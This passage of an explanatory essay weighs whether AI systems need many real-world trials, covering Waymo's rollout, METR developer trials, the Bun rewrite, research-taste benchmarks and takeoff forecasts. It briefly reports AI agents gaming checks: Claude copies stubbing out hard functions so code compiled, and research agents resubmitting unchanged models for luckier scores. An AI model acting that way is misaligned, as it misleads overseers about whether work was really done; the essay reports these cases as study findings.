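Cotra replies that general ability and simulated practice could greatly reduce the need for real experience. She suggests that after ten million practice runs in video games, a system might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Suppose each example is a case that takes a month, and 1,000 copies of the system each handle one case at a time. Ten million cases would take over 800 years, and 10,000 would take ten months. A million copies could also finish ten million cases in ten months, if enough clients were willing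 to use an untrained lawyer.

Her numbers are only an illustration. She also disputes Narayanan's account of why capable systems are unreliable. She thinks they lack one or two specific skills, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that a system with those skills might not need vast amounts of practice in each job. In 2025 she said she could find no good test of learning from few examples. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided one, and its 2026 scores support her view, but only for games, where every move gets immediate feedback, unlike work in a law firm.

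Some goals also get harder to reach as the technology improves. Narayanan points out that running a successful company means having an edge over competitors, and an AI gives no edge if all the competitors use it too. A better system might then fail about as often as the old one, much as better design tools didn't raise the share of chips that worked the first time.

Narayanan says he would change his mind if developers produced any real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A reliable shopping agent would also convince him, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect costs to remain a barrier for long.

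### Driverless cars

In 2005 a car from Stanford University won a US Defense Department race by driving itself across 132 miles of desert. In 2009 Google began the self-driving project that later became Waymo. Waymo started charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. The paid service therefore came 13 years after the desert race, and public driverless rides came almost two years after that.

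Simulation did not remove the need for real driving. By late 2018 Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million miles on public roads and about 7 billion in simulation, and the company still kept safety drivers in most of its cars. This is evidence that a self-driving system could not be developed mostly in a laboratory, at least with the simulators and AI of that time.

Expansion has been much faster. The 2026 numbers come from Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*, CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* and Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

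| Date | Cities or metro areas with a Waymo service |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 5 |
| Late February 2026 | 10 |
| September 2026 | 14 |

(New cities open gradually, so the first riders often need an invitation.)

Each new city probably needs less test driving than the last, because a car that has learned to handle cyclists in Phoenix doesn't have to start again in Dallas. But the launch dates don't prove this. Waymo opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day in February, so it must have prepared them at the same time, and a company with more cars and staff can do that even if every city needs as much testing as before. Waymo may also have chosen easy cities, since all four have wide roads and little snow.

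The time per city is also hard to establish. Waymo confirmed its Dallas plans in 2025 and opened there less than 14 months later. Tampa, which opened in September 2026, isn't on Geo News' January list of planned cities. Preparation there may have taken less than eight months, or the list may have been incomplete. A proper comparison would need the number of test miles in each city before the first driverless ride, and how often a safety driver had to take over.

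Waymo still repeats some of this work in each new place. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company would begin there by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

Companies do some of the driving to show that their cars are safe rather than to train them. Driving in the United States causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, so a company needs at least that many miles to show with 95% confidence, from deaths alone, that its cars are safer. If each car drives 150 miles a day, that would take 100 cars about 46 years, and the nearly 3,900 cars that Waymo had in June 2026 about 14 months.

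Safer cars are more likely to pass the test. Cars with half the human death rate would drive 250 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, while cars with a tenth of the human rate would do so 74% of the time. But even a perfect driver would have to drive all 250 million miles. Companies can get evidence sooner by counting injuries and minor crashes, which are far more common, though they then have to assume that fewer minor crashes also mean fewer deaths.

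Waymo had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Tesla, which began its robotaxi service in 2025, had driven about 3.3 million by October 2026 and was already carrying passengers without a supervisor in eight Texas and Florida cities. Tesla also had years of data from its customers' cars, so its low driverless mileage doesn't show that a late starter needs little experience. That mileage is also too low to estimate a death rate, since human drivers would average about 0.04 deaths over the same distance.

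### Software developers

Software is a better place to look for fast deployment, since a failed program rarely hurts anyone. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

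Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to make them faster. One plausible reason for the slowdown is that they knew a great deal about their projects that the AI didn't.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason.

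Developers keep some tasks back, which probably hides part of the benefit. If they keep back a third of their tasks, and AI saves 50% of the time on those and 4% on the rest, the overall saving is about 19%. METR also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their times hard to record.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for longer, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for checking) from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer before and after they started using AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year.

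| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company reached its target after ten months, but AI may not explain all of the increase. He et al. compared developers who had adopted AI with other developers at the company in the same month. They attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI, of which only about 12% came when a developer first adopted it and the rest came as the developer used it. Methods that average over the whole period after adoption give estimates from 14% to 42%, and the low estimates aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

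The gain was 44% in code repositories from 2022 or later and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. Old code tends to contain more decisions that nobody recorded, which would fit Narayanan's argument, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but people's use of new apps did not.

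Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI output and human effort can't easily replace each other. A simplified version with one human stage shows how this works. If AI multiplies the amount of code by A and human effort stays the same, final output is multiplied by

(½ A⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the study's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. The equal weights are an assumption. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the limit for any amount of code because people still have to do their part. The limit would rise if AI also took over the human stage. The study relies mostly on public code, so it may miss gains in software that firms write for themselves.

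### Eleven days for a year's work

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used one of its models before release.)

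Bun's Rust rewrite went quickly because it allowed a huge number of trials. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They wrote most of the code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked at first. A check found about 16,000 errors. Bun's servers then tested 135 builds, and Sumner adopted the last one after it passed on all six types of computer. An engineer working by hand might have made fewer mistakes but would have taken far longer.

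Several things made this possible. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to discover what users wanted. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. They included over a million checks, and a failed test harmed nobody and usually showed where to look for the bug. Sumner could decide on his own to replace the code, and he knew it well enough to spot when the process was going wrong.

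The copies also found ways to pass checks without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. He told other copies of Claude, whose only job was to find faults, to reject such workarounds. Even so, 19 known faults got through all the tests, mostly where similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages. Sumner says his team has fixed them all.

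Releasing the Rust version of Bun took longer than writing it. The team merged the new code on 14 May, replacing the old, and Anthropic's Claude Code began using it on 17 June. On 19 July, Willison (2026), a programmer who found the Rust version inside his own copy of Claude Code, noted that Bun's latest regular release still predated the switch. That was 66 days after the merge, six times as long as the translation took. The team used some of that time for 11 rounds of security review.

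### Why deployment takes time

A slow deployment doesn't show that a system needs many attempts. People may be busy checking its work, or the organisation may not be ready to use it. These causes leave different traces:

| Cause of delay | What to look for in the data | Effect of greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs more attempts | Many rejected tries or revisions for each success | Fewer tries, if the missing facts are available |
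| People need time to check | Finished work waiting for review, and more work per reviewer | Fewer errors and better automatic checks, but rare failures still take a long time to measure |
| The organisation changes slowly | Approved systems that few people use, or the same system doing well in one firm and badly in another | Small, unless AI takes over the work of reorganising or new firms replace old ones |

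At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to approval. They went through no more rounds of revision, so the AI wasn't obviously failing more often. But the number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. This suggests that the bottleneck was checking rather than failed attempts.

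Queues can suddenly make such a bottleneck worse. Suppose reviewers can check 12 changes a day. In the simplest model of a queue, when 10 changes arrive each day, each takes half a day to get through, and when 11.5 arrive, each takes two days. If more than 12 arrive, the queue grows without limit. A faster author adds to the queue, but greater accuracy can shorten it by reducing the number of attempts each change needs. If each attempt takes a day of work and two days of review, a change that needs four attempts takes 12 days, and one that succeeds the first time takes three.

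Organisations can also clear the queue by checking less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Skipping review saves time now but removes a chance to learn what went wrong. In He and colleagues' data, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

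Slow organisational change is harder to identify. Output at the company kept rising for nine months after developers adopted AI, which suggests that they were learning to use it and changing how they worked. But the AI models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. In a clean test, firms would all use the same model and it would stay unchanged, so any further rise in output would have to come from the people or the organisation.

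Slow deployment delays AI progress only to the extent that developers need to learn from it. Cotra worries that AI companies will put most of their effort into using AI for their own research, earn just enough from products to keep going, and enter the wider economy late with a far more capable system. Narayanan thinks this unlikely because he expects much of the learning to happen through deployment, and he notes that these companies have already had to put more work into products than they wanted. He says he would change his mind on much of this if the companies quickly gave their internal AI systems broad authority, such as leading teams or moving large sums of money.

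## Whether AI systems choose better experiments in AI research

Once AI systems can write the code for an experiment, computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. Suppose a company's chips can handle 1,000 test runs a month, and 50 of those runs give useful results. Writing code ten times faster doesn't help if the chips are already in constant use. Choosing better experiments, so that 100 of the 1,000 runs are useful, helps as much as doubling the number of chips. This is why some forecasting models treat research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, as a multiplier on computing power.

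Companies don't seem to have handed the choice of experiments over to AI yet. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. Many of the most impressive results come from AI systems that pursue research goals set by people, which takes different skills from deciding what is worth trying.

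### A task with a clear score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training wouldn't speed up by a factor of 52, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

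On this task, the model can easily and reliably test each change by timing the code, then keep the change if the code got faster and undo it otherwise. If each useful change makes the code 1.2 times as fast, the model needs about 6 useful changes to make it 3 times as fast and about 22 to make it 52 times as fast. It could find those 22 by choosing well, or by testing hundreds of changes and keeping the few that work. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tries, so the result shows that Claude got much better at this type of research but not that it needed fewer tries.

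### Judging research proposals

Most research projects can't be judged that quickly, so someone has to decide in advance which ones are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can make this decision for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the final test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The AI model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

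Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched these preferences 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as chance. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning, so more reasoning may help, but the margin of error is about ten points either way.

Fable 5 made many of its mistakes on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of these 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave proposals too much credit for answering the question closely, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

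More seriously, TASTE treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Kanke describes research in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. So a model that disagrees with the ten researchers in TASTE could sometimes be right.

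Other tests use later publications instead of opinions. In TastyBench, AI models compared 38 papers from early 2024 to pick the ones whose citations grew fastest. Three leading models from late 2025 did badly, but no people took the test, so we don't know whether researchers would have done better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asked six models for over 90,000 proposals based on the research available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited and 18% at matching their ideas.

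Both tests score a model on how well it predicts what other researchers will do, which may differ from what they should do. An excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would lower a model's score in *IdeaTaste*.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step within a project. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

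These figures overstate how well the models would do on a typical decision, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the researcher chooses badly one time in five, a model that wins 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would win about 29% overall. It would be a poor replacement for the researcher, but it could be a useful adviser if she could tell when to follow its suggestions. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have worked out.

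Kanke had six models read seven recent papers on language models and propose 415 small experiments in sets of five. The models also predicted the results and ranked the experiments within each set. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

The model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have. But Kanke could not show that the top choice was any better than the experiment the model had written down first. The AI judges rated 194 of the models' experiments sound, valuable and new, but there is little evidence that the models could pick the best ones to run. The study covered only seven papers, though, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the models' choices.

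### Experiments on a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The model under test acts as the researcher and only describes experiments. A second AI agent, the same one for every model, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each of the eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data, allows 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same agent and the same limit on chip time, and *TasteVal* compares the models with the best human attempt on each task.

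Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best expert with 2.3 times less chip time on average (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), or about 17 hours instead of 40. This is good evidence that an AI system can now choose experiments better than experts in at least some AI research. The leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

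The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. A small lead in quality can look like a large saving in chip time. For example, if every doubling of chip time adds five points to a researcher's score, and one researcher stays six points ahead of another, the second will need 2.3 times as much chip time to reach any given score.

The tasks were also easier to learn from than most research at a leading AI company, because scoring a result typically took under ten minutes and involved little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times as efficient as the experts to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see their scores, and they might also have done worse without them.

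The models were worse than the best experts at handling noise. Those experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Skipping repeats saves runs at first but can lead a researcher to build on a lucky result.

The models also didn't come up with anything really new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. The test measures how well a researcher adjusts and combines known methods on a problem somebody else has picked.

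### Many short runs

AI agents have also carried out whole research projects. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for a way to train a strong AI model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, but they worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. People had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

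*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a better idea of how many trials such a success can take. In the study, agents tried to correct ten types of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one in a run of about half an hour, and shared the results.

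The study collected human ideas for seven problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. In 6.4 hours, five agents could have finished about 60 half-hour runs. By the end, they had made about 150 scored attempts per problem and 1,601 in total.

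Taking the best of 150 attempts also favours lucky ones. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be over 2.5 standard deviations too high. The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Luck can't explain the whole result, though, because the top methods also improved behaviour on tests that the agents had never seen.

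Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents may already be as good as experienced researchers at choosing where to start, or the starting point may matter little when an agent can test so many variations that it soon finds something better. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would not apply if each test took a month.

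The researchers expect progress to slow on problems that only show up during long tasks. If five agents share 150 half-hour runs, each agent's 30 runs take 15 hours. If each run took three days, those 30 runs would take three months.

### When agents give up too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, which gave the agents no score to improve. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with a budget of $3,000 for using the model and more for experiments. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

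The agents could do all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with their computers. They also started with ideas similar to those of the human researchers, but gave up on them too quickly. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. It tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. Although it had over 100 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work.

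Kirgis and colleagues say that many of the tests were too small to support such conclusions. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas. An agent can therefore make few attempts at each idea because it has misread the evidence. These agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

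A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, although it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the failures are so basic that bias probably doesn't explain them.

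A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a more favourable claim, announcing that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. The announcement doesn't separate small corrections from changes of direction, so it isn't clear how much of the judgement came from people. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

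### Fewer experiments or more of them

Most of the gains so far seem to come from running more experiments faster. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded by making about 150 attempts per problem. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the experiments were useful, a figure that would show whether its researchers and agents were choosing better experiments.

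*TasteVal* is the main evidence of better choices, because all the participants had the same budget. But it measures chip time rather than the number of trials. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran its own code instead of using the assistant, it did about three times as many training runs and performed about equally well for the same chip time. So even with the same model and budget, the number of runs depends partly on how the work is organised.

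Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace chip time. They made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. It began to predict results and to set rules for stopping runs that were going badly. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with chip time but raised the total cost by 53%. If the 1.38 figure is right, the extra thinking replaced a little over a quarter of the chip time. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit.

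An agent could save more by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. The simplest method is to assume that the last score will repeat. Models have closed about half the gap between that method and a perfect predictor, which would still make some errors because scores vary randomly between runs. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by late 2030, at least for experiments that adjust and combine known methods.

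## How to turn fewer trials into a forecast of AI progress

Since trials take up only part of the time that research needs, it helps to start a forecast with one typical project:

1. Divide the project's calendar time into thinking, which here includes writing code, and waiting for trials. Trials that run side by side count as one round.
2. Estimate how much the AI would reduce each part.
3. Keep the irreducible trials at their full length.
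4. Only then add feedback, the effect that better AI systems have on the speed of later research.

Amdahl's law covers the first three steps. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, but it applies to any process whose stages follow each other. If the stages take shares f₁, f₂ and so on of the original time, and become s₁, s₂ and so on times as fast, the speed-up of the whole process is

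1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

A stage that takes as long as before has s = 1. If that stage took 60% of the original time, the whole process can become at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 days of thinking and 30 training runs of two days each, one after another. An AI thinks 50 times as fast as the people it replaces:

| What changes | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
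|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 days | 60 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Faster thinking only | 0.8 | 60 | 60.8 | 1.6 |
| Faster thinking and 10 runs | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Faster thinking and 3 runs | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| Faster thinking, 20 waiting days unavoidable, the other 40 cut tenfold | 0.8 | 24 | 24.8 | 4.0 |

Cutting the runs to ten without thinking faster would give a speed-up of only 1.67. Making both changes would give a speed-up of 4.8, compared with 2.7 from multiplying their separate effects. The combined effect is larger because each change shortens the stage that limits the benefit of the other.

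In the bottom row, the 20 unavoidable days limit the speed-up to a factor of five, however fast the rest becomes. Thinking 500 times as fast instead of 50 would raise the speed-up only from 4.0 to 4.2. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into estimating the unavoidable trials than the AI's thinking speed.

An AI may also have to think more to need fewer runs. If needing only three runs took ten times as much thinking, the AI would have to think for eight days instead of 0.8, and the speed-up would fall from 14.7 to 7.1.

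### Where the numbers can come from

The best available figure for the saving in AI research comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, in which the best human experts used 2.3 times as much chip time as the leading model. If waiting falls in proportion, the 100-day project becomes 3.7 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 6.9. When the researchers hid the scoring method, an earlier model needed nearly twice as much chip time as the experts. At that rate the project would take 112 days instead of 100, even though the model thinks faster than people.

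Where nobody has measured the saving, the share of trials that fail gives a rough idea of how many runs an agent could save by choosing better. The Decoder describes METR's analysis of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 improvements, the contestants made training 33 times as fast, with little help from AI agents. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If four runs in five test such ideas, an agent that could recognise them all in advance would need a fifth as many runs. It would save less if some of the failures taught the contestants what to try next.

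### The AI Futures Model

One project tells us nothing about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, adds that step. In simplified form, its central equation is

growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

S is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to train an equally good model. Multiplying S by the actual training compute gives *effective compute*, the forecasting model's main measure of AI capability.

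T is research taste, measured as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A researcher with a taste of 3 gets as much from 10 experiments as a median researcher gets from 30. If intelligent agents need fewer trials, the model represents this as a higher T.

X is experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Each is a fairly poor substitute for the other. Both have diminishing returns, so doubling the number of coders counts as only about 1.4 times as much coding labour, and doubling the compute counts as about 1.6 times as much compute. The modellers are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour alone would speed up a company's work, and their 90% range is from 2 to about 200 times.

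β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort (T × X) stays the same, every doubling of software efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

Better taste can offset this. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, while throughput and training compute stay fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, improvements in taste alone keep progress accelerating, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, progress slows unless something else speeds it up.

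Small differences in m matter a great deal. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take this long:

| Doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 years |
| 0.8 | 20 years |
| 0 | 1,023 years |

In simulations using the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, improvements in taste alone sustain acceleration 38% of the time. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. Superintelligence could still arrive quickly, because growing compute and coding automation also speed up progress. Lifland's simulations give a 43% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. His own estimate is 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

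The weakest input is the rate at which AI research taste improves. Direct tests of research taste barely existed in 2025, so the modellers estimated this rate from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. The central equation also has no term for the length of a run, so a forecaster has to check separately whether the predicted speed leaves enough time for the runs.

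### From the best researchers to superhuman ones

The model sets the taste of the median human researcher at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7. The modellers assume that each further standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5. An AI a little over nine standard deviations above the median would therefore have a taste of 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50.

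Nobody has observed a researcher that far above the median, so the figure of 50 is an extrapolation. The modellers asked 12 people about the value of better researchers, and their answers implied roughly the same gain per standard deviation from the median to the 90th percentile as from the 90th percentile to the top. This is some evidence that the factor is constant among people, but not that it stays constant for an AI far beyond them.

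One reason for doubt is that a researcher can only choose among the experiments somebody has thought of. If the best of these is ten times as valuable as the average, always choosing the best yields a tenfold gain over choosing at random. A superhuman researcher might think of better experiments, perhaps including many that no person could have found, and then the gains might grow faster beyond the human range than within it. The modellers cap taste, but the level of the cap is another guess.

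Even a taste of 50 might speed up a project by less than 50 times. In the 100-day project, it would cut 30 runs to 0.6 of a run. If the AI has to do at least one full run, the project takes 2.8 days, a speed-up of 36. Any irreducible trials would lower the speed-up further.

### AI 2027 and Tom Davidson's estimates

In the interview with Patel, Alexander says that AI 2027 uses an "R&D progress multiplier", the number of months of ordinary progress that a company makes in one month with AI's help. In the scenario, the multiplier is about 5 for algorithms in early 2027 and reaches 25 with an AI that can replace the best human researchers.

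A multiplier of 25 would mean finishing the 100-day project in four days. Thinking would take 0.8 of those days, leaving time for only one two-day run. So choosing better experiments would hardly be enough by itself, and the AI would also need to shorten the runs or do many at once.

The multiplier also applies only to algorithms. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress and more compute for the other half, a multiplier of 25 makes total progress 13 times as fast (0.5 × 25 + 0.5).

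AI Futures Project has since found mistakes in the model behind AI 2027. The model left out the compute that experiments need, and a bug made it overstate how much AI systems would help in the years before full automation. It also implied that if AI doubled research productivity, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. If ideas get harder to find, the effect is much smaller. For example, if β is 1 and software efficiency normally triples every year, permanently doubling research effort eventually puts a company less than eight months ahead of where it would have been. Together with new estimates, the corrections made the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later.

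Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has estimated the value of smarter researchers separately from that of more researchers. His median settings imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research four times as fast through smarter researchers alone. When he recalculated this using AI 2027's survey of researchers and another forecaster's estimate of the compute that separates weaker experts from stronger ones, he got a factor of 2.2 instead of four. He concluded that he might have given researcher quality too much weight.

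After three tenfold increases in effective compute, research would be 64 times as fast by the higher estimate and about 11 times as fast by the lower one. In the AI Futures Model, the higher estimate corresponds to an m of about 0.6 and the lower one to about 0.34. If β were 0.5, acceleration would be sustained only under the higher estimate.

### Does scarce compute cap the gain?

If an AI company suddenly has far more researchers but the same number of chips, its progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute, the measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and human effort. If this elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping.

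Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means thinking and compute are good substitutes.

They then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, which take more compute every year. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra thinking useless without extra experiments.

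To see how much this matters, suppose a company gets 900 times as much thinking and no more experiments. If both inputs have equal weight, its research effort grows by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, total compute) | about 300 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model, median) | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 (roughly Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | 1 |

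(The row for the AI Futures Model uses only its elasticity, without its diminishing returns to coders and compute.)

We can't tell from the data which row is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This fixes the number of large experiments, so the data provide little evidence of what happens when a company can run more. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

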